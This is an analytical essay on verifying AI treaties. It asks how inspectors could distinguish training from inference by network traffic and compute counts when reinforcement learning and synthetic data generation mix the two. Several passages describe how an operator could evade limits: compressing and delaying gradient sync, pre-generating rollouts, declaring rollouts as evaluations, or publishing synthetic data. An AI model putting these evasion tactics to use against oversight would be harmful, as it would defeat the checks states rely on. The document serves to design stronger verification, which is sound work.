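# Telling AI training from inference when reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation mix the two

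## How training and inference differ on a data center's network

Training produces or improves an AI model, and inference runs a model to get output from it. Both use specialized chips called accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and often the same ones in the same data centers. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would restrict training and permit inference, so inspectors would have to determine which of the two a data center is doing. One way is to measure the traffic on its internal network, because conventional training moves far more data between groups of accelerators than inference does. Reinforcement learning complicates this because it is a form of training that consists largely of inference. So does synthetic data generation, in which a developer runs a model to write data for later training.

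### The computations

A language model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own index in a fixed vocabulary. In a forward pass, the accelerators run tokens through the model's layers to predict the next token. The model generates an answer by repeating this process, one token at a time.

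Training adds a backward pass. The training program compares the prediction with the token that came next in the text, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would have affected the error. It uses these results, called gradients, one for every weight, to adjust the weights. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a new model learns from a very large body of text. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes such runs as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators, connected by fast links, to compute thousands or millions of gradient updates over weeks or months.

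Pretraining uses so much text that developers split it among many copies of the model. The copies must stay identical, so after every step they exchange their gradients, average them and apply the same change. This exchange, called gradient synchronization, is the main reason pretraining is conspicuous on the network, because every few seconds each copy sends and receives about as much data as the model itself contains.

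Serving means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and it needs only forward passes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, point out that the tokens one copy of the model takes in and puts out don't depend on any other copy, so an operator can cut the copies off from each other and still serve users. One copy of a large model can occupy dozens of accelerators, which exchange a great deal of data in both training and serving, so the difference shows up only in the traffic between copies.

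Post-training is further training of a pretrained model, and reinforcement learning is now a major form of it. The model attempts a task such as a mathematics or programming problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain that rollouts consist mainly of token generation, which strains an accelerator's memory, while changing the weights requires raw computing speed. Recent systems therefore run the two jobs on separate machines. The generation servers send rollouts to the trainer, which sends back new weights.

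In synthetic data generation, a developer has a model write text, code or worked solutions and later trains a model on them. (This is called distillation when one model learns from another's outputs.) The writing stage is inference because it computes no gradients, and it can happen months before the training that uses its output, or in a different building.

### Why proposals restrict training and permit inference

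One reason to distinguish training from inference is that training can take far more chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a cluster of only a few. Inspectors who want to prevent a dangerous model from being trained can therefore concentrate on large sites. Once it exists, they would have to watch every small cluster able to run a copy. Copies are easy to make because the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. A state that had deleted all its copies might also be unable to prove it to a rival.

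Barnett would permit inference on existing models because he judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous. Permitting it also means that states give up much less by joining an agreement. As a last resort, states that trusted no monitoring equipment could switch off their chips and invite foreign inspectors to confirm it, but they would lose the economic benefits of every AI service that ran on those chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a similar agreement, which caps training compute and keeps current AI applications in use. Its chip monitoring begins by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set numerical compute thresholds, and all four include a cap on total training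 compute.

The argument is weak because it requires both that the permitted models are safe to run and that running them does not yield a more dangerous model. Barnett partly concedes this, noting that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, and that future developments might blur the line between training and inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and calls the idea that training compute determines capability empirically false at the frontier, partly because a model can achieve more when it gets more compute during use. That objection concerns how much a fixed set of weights can do. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are a more direct problem for a treaty because they use the output of inference to change the weights.

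### Who checks, and with what

In the literature, the prover is the party that operates the computers, and the verifier is the party that checks its claims. They might be a company and its regulator, or two rival states. Shavit assumes the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The methods that follow are therefore judged by whether they would work against such a prover, since a method that sorts honest workloads correctly may still fail against an operator who has redesigned a training run to look like serving.

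A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside security features in the chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Precise accounting might require a tap or sensor for every chip, or millions of devices. Using one per server rack would be far cheaper but leave larger margins of error.

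A tap's location determines what it can reveal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a tap for the links between a data center and the outside world. The device computes hashes of the traffic, short fingerprints that can't be turned back into the original data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. If the verifier challenges a hash, the prover must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the two sides can check it without showing the verifier the plaintext. The design is meant to stop a prover from carrying the results of secret work out of the building. It does not directly stop the work itself, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the internal network for that. A training run that fits inside one site synchronizes its gradients over those internal cables,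 so a tap at the outer boundary would miss that traffic.

A bandwidth limit is simpler. It caps how much data can pass between groups of accelerators in a given time, without anyone needing to know what the data contains. How well it works depends on how much training traffic differs from serving traffic.

### The example site

Our example is a data center with 100 racks of 72 accelerators each, 7,200 in all. It runs a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that Sarbakysh and Moskvin use for their estimate. The model has 671 billion parameters (weights), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. We assume that each rack holds one copy of the model and that the verifier measures what enters and leaves each rack.

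The rack is a natural boundary because, in designs such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, very fast links join all 72 accelerators inside it. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* puts an ordinary data center network port at 50 GB a second per accelerator, one-eighteenth of what those links provide, so operators have good reason to keep a single model copy's heavy traffic inside the rack. *Article II* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names a single rack of this type as an example of a cluster that the treaty would cover.

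Suppose first that the site is pretraining. Each gradient takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin take ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for one step. For each rack:

671 × 10⁹ gradients × 2 bytes = 1.342 × 10¹² bytes (1.342 TB) sent per step, and as much received

2 × 1.342 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a figure of 2.6 × 10¹¹ but use 10¹¹ in their calculations, a difference that doesn't matter here. If each accelerator had a port that could send 50 GB a second, the rack could send 3.6 TB a second, and the gradients would take up about 4% of that. Standard equipment can easily carry this load, so only a deliberate limit would prevent it.

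Now suppose that the same rack is serving. At 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator and two bytes a token:

10,000 tokens × 72 accelerators × 2 bytes = 1.44 × 10⁶ bytes per second, or about 1.4 MB

Pretraining therefore needs roughly 190,000 times as much traffic across the rack's boundary as serving does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a similar ratio, around 100,000, in an experiment with two servers.

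An earlier estimate, in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), was even wider. It used published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and treated a group of 128 accelerators as the unit.

| | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Accelerators in the group | 72 | 128 |
| Time per training step | 10 s | 6.2 s |
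| Gradient traffic, each direction | 134 GB/s | 131 GB/s |
| Tokens per second per accelerator | 10,000 | about 310 |
| Token traffic | 1.44 MB/s | 85 KB/s |
| Gradient traffic (one direction) ÷ token traffic | about 93,000 | about 1.5 million |

The gradient traffic is nearly the same in both columns. Almost all the difference comes from serving, where the later estimate assumes that each accelerator handles about thirty times as many tokens. Part of that increase comes from better hardware and software, and part from the model's design. All 671 billion weights need gradients in a training step, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, so generation takes much less computation than the model's size suggests. Faster inference narrows the gap between training and inference traffic, so a limit that leaves ample room for serving in one year may restrict it a few years later.

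### How firm the numbers are

The rate of 10,000 tokens a second is near the top of what current racks achieve, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin qualify it with "or lower". The rate depends heavily on how many requests are in progress at once. When SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek-R1 on racks of 72 accelerators, each accelerator reached roughly 1,000 tokens a second with around 20 requests in progress. With 700 to 900, the published costs per token imply between 11,500 and 12,500 tokens a second. In a test that StorageReview covered, four such racks together reached millions of tokens a second on the same model, which is consistent with 10,000 for each of their 288 accelerators, or 2.9 million in total. An operator who favors quick responses over volume will therefore send less across the boundary than the example assumes. At 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator, the gap grows to nearly two million.

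Two bytes per token is a fair allowance for the text itself. Scher and Thiergart note that an index into a vocabulary of 128,000 entries takes 17 bits, slightly more than two bytes, and that compression could make it far smaller. But commercial services also send formatting, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate adds about 200 bytes per token when a chatbot streams its answer word by word. A rack sending all 720,000 tokens a second in that form would put out about 145 MB a second, and the gap would shrink to a factor of less than 2,000. A gateway outside the rack can easily add the formatting instead, but a verifier who measures traffic after the formatting is added could mistake a busy chatbot for something more suspicious.

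Serving also causes heavy traffic at times, because a rack must load the model before it can answer any requests. At two bytes per weight, the model is 1.342 TB, the same size as one set of gradients. Transferring it at 1.44 MB per second would take almost eleven days, so any workable rule has to allow faster loads occasionally. Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe that a model load runs in only one direction, unlike gradient synchronization, which should help a verifier tell them apart.

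The assumptions on the training side matter more. The figure of 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes describes ordinary pretraining, in which every weight changes and the copies synchronize in full after each step. The figure is, if anything, low, because some common ways of averaging gradients move more data. However, a developer trying to hide a training run would not train in the ordinary way. Scher and Thiergart judge that a run could plausibly synchronize a hundred times less often and compress what it sends a hundredfold, though they warn that multiplying the two savings is imprecise. At the example site, the combined reduction would cut gradient traffic from 134 GB a second to about 13 MB a second in each direction, only nine times what serving needs. Fine-tuning methods that train a small fraction of the weights also cut traffic, because there are fewer gradients to send.

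Evasion of that kind takes deliberate effort, but reinforcement learning departs from the ordinary pattern simply because most of its work is generating tokens. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the contrast they rely on holds primarily for pretraining in which all the weights change, and they leave reinforcement learning to later research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance. A rack that produces rollouts exchanges no gradients with its neighbors. It takes in tasks and puts out tokens, much as a serving rack does, and occasionally receives new weights. A rack that generates synthetic training data may not even receive new weights. This leaves open how much of the five-orders-of-magnitude difference remains when inference is part of training.

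## Deciding which computation the treaty counts as training

A treaty that restricts training has to define it before anyone can check compliance, and the definition has to address inference that feeds training. The treaty could count only the computation of gradients, or everything that contributes to a model. Instead of counting computation, it could forbid any change to weights in use, permit only registered weights (those whose fingerprint the verifier received before use), or judge each computation by its purpose. The choice determines which runs are legal and how much a verifier has to find out about them.

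### The limits in MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has drafted a treaty that measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. Its *Article IV*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Parties must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, with the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval.

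People could keep using pre-treaty models of any size, as MIRI explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. But Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty counts any further training of those models as post-training, so the lower limit applies.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, has the same thresholds but a stricter approval process. In the website draft, a run may go ahead if the international authority neither responds within 30 days nor asks for more time. The summary requires approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Its Article VII also lets a technical body restrict interconnect bandwidth where that is characteristic of prohibited training, so the definition of training determines what those limits must prevent.

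Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Its examples include reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model produces its own training data by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning therefore counts as training, but the article doesn't specify which operations in a run count toward the limit. "Process" could mean only the optimization step or the whole loop, including data generation. The mention of self-play supports the broader reading because self-play consists mostly of generation.

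The treaty's text seems not to count generating synthetic data as training. The same article lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", which matter for the treaty's restrictions on research, but omits it from the definition of a training run. A lawyer for the prover would point to that omission.

Neither article has a rule for adding up successive runs. An operator who put one model through ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² operations each would stay below the limit every time, unless the authority decided to treat them as a single run. The authority would know about the runs, since each is large enough to require a report.

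### A run that is legal by one count and illegal by another

Suppose the operator of the example site uses its 671-billion-parameter model, which existed before the treaty, to generate 2 trillion tokens of rollouts. The trainer uses 200 billion of those tokens and discards the rest.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual approximations. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six because the backward pass adds four. Only active parameters count, and this model has 37 billion of them.

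Gradient work: 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 4.4 × 10²² operations

Generation: 2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations

Total: about 1.9 × 10²³ operations

If only the gradient computation counts, the run uses less than half of the permitted 10²³ operations. The operator has to report it but may carry it out. If generation counts too, the run uses almost twice the limit and the treaty bans it.

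Better measurement would not settle the matter, because each total would stay on its current side of the limit even with an error of 30% in either direction, the most that the European Commission tolerates in estimates of this kind. The operator also could not lower the count by using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, as generation servers often do, because Article II counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

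How much generation adds to the total depends on how selective the operator is. Training on one token takes as much computation as generating three, so if the operator used every rollout, generation would add only a third to the gradient work. With the same 200 billion training tokens, the example run would be legal by both counts if the operator generated fewer than about 750 billion tokens to get them, and so used more than about 27% of the model's output. Generation made up nearly all the computation for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go entirely through self-play. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move during its training took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on that move took about 10¹¹, so a count of gradient work alone would have recorded around 0.2% of the computation.

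Generation on this scale is also quick enough that an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it. At 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator, the example site could produce all 2 trillion tokens in less than eight hours. At 1,000, it would take a little over three days.

### Counting gradients, or everything that contributed

Counting only gradient work has practical advantages. A developer can calculate the total before the run begins from the model's size and the number of training tokens. The rule does not count serving, and it covers the computation that produces the most conspicuous network traffic. It misses methods that search for better weights without computing gradients, but these are easy to include, as Article II does by referring to "gradient-based or other search/learning methods".

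The more serious weakness is that not counting generation toward the treaty's limit gives developers an incentive to do more of it. A developer near the limit will generate more rollouts, filter them more strictly and train on the best. This already makes technical sense for reinforcement learning, so it would be hard to tell a developer who was evading the limit from one who was following good practice.

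The EU's AI Act takes the broader approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings additional duties for its developer. Recital 111 counts toward this total any computation "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) doubted that the threshold would capture the source of reasoning models' capabilities unless the Act's phrase about cumulative compute was stretched quite far.

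Six months later, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) did some of that stretching. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data they discarded. In the Commission's illustration, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for generating all 100, because selecting the best 10 required the other 90. The example run keeps the same share of its samples, so its total by this method is 1.9 × 10²³.

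The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act count some inference as training, although the Act's compute threshold places no duty on inference as such. *Beyond Training* nonetheless lists the Act among the regimes that do not address inference. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

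California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law mentions reinforcement learning explicitly, as MIRI's draft does, but its wording leaves unclear whether generating rollouts counts.

A treaty could not copy the European guidelines unchanged, because rival states could exploit several of their exemptions. The guidelines let developers leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A state could therefore publish a large synthetic dataset and let its own laboratories train on it. Developers may also leave out evaluations, which are tests that do not improve the model. But a test and a rollout can produce identical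 transcripts, so an operator could declare rollouts as an evaluation and train on the results later.

One objection from industry is that developers seldom put a whole synthetic dataset into the final training mixture, so the compute used to generate it is a poor guide to what the model gained. This is a reasonable objection to counting abandoned experiments, and the Commission exempts failed experiments whose results the developer discards. The objection is weaker for rollouts, because selecting among them is part of the training method.

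Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. Computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. Self-play therefore counts, but generating ordinary synthetic data does not, because another developer could reuse the data, though they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests it should count.

The test is hard to apply to methods between those two. In a case study of the open model Tülu 405B, Erben and colleagues treat answers that the model wrote before a training stage, and the scores that another model gave them, as reusable data that does not count as training. A developer could exploit this by generating rollouts in large batches and storing them before training begins. Erben and colleagues themselves warn that every definition encourages designs that technically comply but evade its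 intent.

They would also excuse developers from tracking techniques in detail if those techniques together use less than 20% of total training compute. That may suit a threshold on a model's entire training, but not MIRI's separate limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, the model the example is based on. The generation in the example is less than 4% of that total, yet it takes the run over the post-training limit.

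Another problem with counting everything that contributed is that nobody may know at the time whether a computation will contribute. A chatbot's answer is serving when the user receives it, but the developer may train on the conversation six months later. If the computation behind the answer then became training compute, the total would quickly become absurdly large. At 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator, the example site performs about 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second while serving, and would reach 10²³ in little more than five hours. Recital 111 suggests that this computation could be excluded, because the operator did not run the model in order to improve it, but the count would then depend on intention.

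A workable compromise would be to count every operation within a declared run, including each forward pass that generates or scores a rollout for it, whether or not the trainer uses the result. To prevent the batching trick, the rule would also have to cover rollouts that the operator stored for the run beforehand. This would put the example run above the limit without counting ordinary serving as training. It would still miss the computation a developer used to generate synthetic data for no particular run.

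### Restricting the weights instead

The other approach restricts what may happen to a model's weights, however little computation it takes. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world "temporarily pauses all new model training runs" after countries declare their computing infrastructure, and probably enforces the pause through "something like inference-only verification".

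The phrase "new model" in that summary is open to dispute. Reinforcement learning on an existing model produces new weights, but an operator could call the result an improved version of the old model. A rule that accelerators may run models but not alter them would avoid this dispute. Rodriguez and Cox's notes on an interview about the plan include a call for engineers to build inference-only retrofit kits, presumably to enforce such a rule on existing servers.

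The argument for forbidding all changes to a model is that small ones can matter. Erben and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Gains on one benchmark do not show that a model has become more capable in general, and the same technique might do less for a large model. Still, a ban on all changes would cover such fine-tuning even when it used too few operations to exceed a compute limit.

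The ban would also stop changes that most governments would welcome. If users discovered a way to get dangerous instructions out of a model, the developer could not train it to refuse. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's governing council vote to allow exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology, and a complete ban would need a similar exception for repairs.

"In use" also needs a careful definition. If it means serving users, the operator can evade the rule by training a second copy and then swapping it in. If it means loaded on any monitored accelerator, the rule bans all training there. Even under this broader definition, a generation server that receives new weights is replacing one file with another, as any operator does when switching between products, and so has not altered a model.

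Permitting only registered weights deals with the swap, because the verifier checks which weights are running, not how they were produced. Cankaya suggests such a rule in a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Developers would need approval before deploying an AI system, even internally, and approval might depend on a standard set of tests. They would also have to give an independent body cryptographic fingerprints of every saved version of a model, along with the intermediate training data, which for reinforcement learning would presumably include the rollouts.

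Registration allows repairs, since a developer can submit the repaired model for approval. It considerably hinders reinforcement learning, because the weights change after each batch of rollouts and every new version would need its own registration. A verifier can test compliance by recomputing a sample of outputs with the registered weights.

Neither rule prevents an approved model from writing training data. A frozen, registered model can generate synthetic data continuously, or produce one very large batch of rollouts for a trainer elsewhere. This is a particular concern for Plan A, whose pause may continue indefinitely if researchers do not learn how to make advanced AI do what people intend. The longer the pause lasted, the more data the permitted models could accumulate, and whoever resumed training first could use all of it.

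### Judging by purpose

A rule based on purpose could cover that data. It would prohibit running a model to produce training material, regardless of the weights and no matter how few operations it takes, but would allow running the same model to answer customers. Recital 111 already refers to what the computation is "intended" to do.

A worked solution to a mathematics problem looks the same whether a student asked for it or a developer plans to train on it, and the developer can change plans after generating it. Cankaya treats running an approved model for a prohibited use as the hardest violation to detect, and expects that a verification system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training. Cankaya's examples are fraud, covert influence campaigns and help with weapons for unapproved users, which at least leave signs in the text. Generating training data may leave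 none in any single answer, so a verifier would have to look at volume, repetition and where the output goes.

### The options on five workloads

The table applies each option to five kinds of work. "Free" means the option doesn't restrict the work, and "counts" means the work's operations go toward a limit. The column on changes to weights assumes the wider meaning, in which the rule protects any weights loaded on a monitored accelerator.

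| Workload | Gradient work only | Everything that contributes | No changes to weights | Registered weights only | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Free | Count, including discarded ones | Free from a frozen model | Free from a registered model; each new version needs registration | Count |
| Reward scoring | Free | Counts | Free if the scoring model stays fixed | Free if the scoring model is registered | Counts |
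| Synthetic data generation | Free | Counts, unless the treaty exempts public data | Free | Free from a registered model | Counts if the data is for training |
| Distillation | Only the student's training counts | The student's training and the teacher's outputs count | Bans the student's training | The student's training needs an exemption | Both stages count |
| Learning from users' traffic | Only the update counts | The update counts; serving is open to dispute | Bans the update | The updated model needs registration | The update counts; serving is free |

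Scoring rewards takes little compute when an ordinary program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, but it can take a substantial amount when another large model has to judge an essay or a long piece of research. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train such a judge, but its general rule would count the compute used to run it for the new model's benefit. Erben and colleagues make the same distinction for judges whose weights stay fixed.

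Distillation is a problem for every option that counts operations. Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues exclude the teacher model's training from the student's total. If a treaty allows existing models of any size, a teacher trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could therefore pass on some of its abilities to a student whose total stayed below 10²⁴. Adding the teacher's training to the total would be no better, because every student of a large model would then exceed the limit, even a tiny one that only sorts email.

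The two options based on weights do best against learning from users' traffic, because they stop the update without anyone having to decide whether the earlier conversations count as training. They do worst against synthetic data. No single option handles all five workloads well, so a treaty would probably need to combine a limit on operations with a requirement to register weights.

### Whether totals tell a verifier enough

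Cankaya argues in a working draft that knowing only a model's total training operations, or how compute is split between training and inference, is not enough to guard against a state secretly developing or deploying AI. A verifier could learn little from these figures about whether the state is running approved models or using them for permitted purposes. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass, from which verifiers would check random samples, but asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

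The example run supports the objection to shares. Gradient work accounts for 23% of its operations and generation for the other 77%. A company that spent 77% of its compute on serving customers and 23% on fine-tuning an unrelated model would report the same split. Both would comply with a rule that no site may devote more than a quarter of its compute to training, although all of the example run's computation goes toward making a model more capable.

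MIRI defends limits on total operations mainly because developers can estimate a run's operations before it starts. It would prefer limits on capabilities, but nobody can measure those until a model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Adapting a list from Erben and colleagues, MIRI also argues that total operations roughly track capabilities, that they correspond to the cost of a run, and that outsiders can verify them by monitoring chips.

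MIRI concedes that the link between compute and capabilities is loose. Better data and algorithms can produce a stronger model with less compute, and researchers know less about how compute used for post-training or inference affects performance than they do about pretraining. This gap in knowledge weakens the case for the 10²³ limit in particular, since that is the limit that applies to reinforcement learning on existing models.

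The first concession affects every fixed number. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and says that newer data suggests a faster decline. After two years of threefold declines, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, more than twice the estimated compute for DeepSeek-R1. MIRI proposes to handle this by setting the limits well below current frontier models, restricting research into better algorithms and letting the treaty's technical body revise the numbers. This is reasonable if the research restrictions work, but they are probably harder to verify than the limits they are meant to protect.

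Cankaya objects to verifying only totals, so the disagreement with MIRI's draft is narrower than it first appears. For any declared run above 10²² operations, the draft already requires code, supervised access to data and saved versions of the model. An inspector could use these to recalculate the operations, including those used for generation, and decide whether the run may proceed. If nobody declares a run, there is no total to check. MIRI calculates that 16 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, would take 730 days at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would reach the post-training limit in 73 days. Lowering the limit would not reveal such a run, so the verifier would need evidence of what the accelerators were doing.

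## Tracing what a reinforcement learning run sends over the network

Traffic between racks can supply some of that evidence. In pretraining, almost all of this traffic is gradients. A reinforcement learning run sends different data over different links, and most of those links carry little more than text. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new weights the trainer sends to the generation servers usually amount to much more data than the rollouts it receives from them. The trainer's accelerators also synchronize gradients with each other, and the generation servers exchange messages with any tools and test programs the tasks require.

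### One cycle from prompt to new weights

The table follows one cycle at a site with separate machines for training and generation. The sizes for rollouts, gradients and weights are for the example site. The other sizes come from RollArt, a system that Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *ROLLART*. They tested it on 128 GPUs and later used it on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

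| Step | What moves | Direction | Rough size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Task text | To the generation servers | Up to 24 KB each | Start of each rollout |
| Sampling | The model's internal results | Within one copy of the model | Heavy, but inside the rack | Continuous |
| Tool use | Commands and results | Both ways, between generation servers and ordinary servers | Up to 2.7 MB per exchange | Every turn |
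| Scoring | A complete rollout, then its score | To the checker and back | Up to 5.2 MB per call | End of each rollout |
| Rollout transfer | Tokens and their probabilities | To the trainer | Up to about 4.3 MB a second per generation rack | As rollouts finish |
| Gradient synchronization | Computed weight changes | Both ways among trainer racks | 1.342 TB each way per exchange | At least once per training step |
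| Weight update | New weights | To the generation servers | Up to 1.342 TB per copy | After one or more training steps |

The generation servers make a group of attempts at each prompt. Many runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Sampling eight attempts adds little to the incoming traffic because prompts are short, but it multiplies the number of outgoing tokens.

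Tasks that involve tools take many turns. In each turn, the model issues a command, a program on an ordinary server runs it, and the result goes back to the model. Software engineering tasks in RollArt take 30 to 50 turns, and the software resends the earlier turns with each request for the next command. If a rollout grew evenly to 32,000 tokens over 50 turns, and its whole history crossed the rack's boundary each time, the rack would take in about 800,000 tokens, or 1.6 MB, for a 64 KB rollout. Incoming traffic could therefore be many times larger than outgoing traffic. However, a coding assistant that resends its conversation history produces the same pattern, so the pattern would not identify the run as training.

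If a language model judges the rollouts, its weights stay fixed during the run, so any machine with a copy of the model can score them. Gao and colleagues first reserved four GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter judge, and average utilization was 7.4%. They then moved scoring to a serverless platform, a shared pool of machines that runs programs on request. A verifier may therefore see rollouts going to a general-purpose service that also handles unrelated work.

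Scoring traffic is much heavier in some forms of distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage. In the last stage of training, the model generates rollouts, and one of twelve specialist models supplies its probabilities for all 196,608 vocabulary entries at every position. Those probabilities would be too much data to send, so the specialist's servers send 4,096 intermediate numbers per token, or about 8 KB at two bytes per number, and the trainer reconstructs the probabilities from them. Scoring every token that one rack at the example site could generate would take 5.9 GB a second, which a tap would easily detect. An operator could avoid this by sending only the specialist's probability for the token the model chose, which takes a few bytes but gives a noisier training signal.

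### The size of the rollout flow

Solar Open 2's generation servers send token IDs to the trainer instead of text. With each token, they send an identifier for the version of the weights that produced it and the log probability those weights gave it. The weights may have changed since, so the trainer compares the old probability with the one the current weights give and ignores tokens for which the two differ too much.

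At the example site, the tokens alone come to the same 1.4 MB a second per rack as in serving. With a four-byte probability added to each two-byte token, the rack sends:

720,000 × 6 bytes = 4.32 × 10⁶ bytes per second, or about 4.3 MB

The version number need not add much data, because long stretches of a rollout usually share one. If the operator used four bytes for each of the three items, the rack would send 8.6 MB a second. That is six times the bare token traffic of serving, but far below the 145 MB a second the rack would send if it streamed chatbot answers with the usual formatting. A limit on network traffic loose enough to allow that streaming would not restrict rollouts.

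Most runs would probably send less than 4.3 MB a second. The rate of 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator is near the top of the range even for serving, and reinforcement learning can be far slower. In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 Huawei accelerators and generated 58 tokens a second per accelerator, counting the accelerators in the trainer. At that rate, a rack of 72 would send about 25 KB a second. The hardware is too different to use this figure as a forecast, but it suggests that 4.3 MB a second is closer to a ceiling than to a typical value.

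Discarding rollouts before the transfer would reduce the flow further. The trainer in the example run uses a tenth of the generated tokens, so if the generation racks discarded the unused rollouts, each would send at most 0.43 MB a second.

Gradient synchronization is still much larger than this, although it can happen less often than in pretraining. Chikhi and colleagues' system took about 215 seconds per iteration. If each trainer rack at the example site exchanged one full set of gradients in that time, its traffic would average 6.2 GB a second in each direction, compared with 134 GB a second in pretraining. The longest iteration in RollArt's production run took 1.5 hours, which would lower the average to about 250 MB a second. A tap that measured traffic every second would still record a large burst, unless the operator spread the exchange out.

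### Shared accelerators and separate pools

Some runs alternate between generation and training on the same accelerators. Hu and colleagues note that the new weights then usually move only within a program or a single server. The weights travel further in *RLBoost* (2025), where the training cluster rearranges them over its fast links, including those between servers, because training and generation divide the model among accelerators differently. Some of this traffic could cross a rack boundary if a copy of the model occupied more than one rack.

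A tap between racks would record little traffic while the accelerators generate rollouts, then heavy gradient traffic in both directions. If the run spans several racks, they all exchange gradients, so none could be mistaken for a serving rack over a full cycle. This layout is therefore the easier one for a verifier to recognize.

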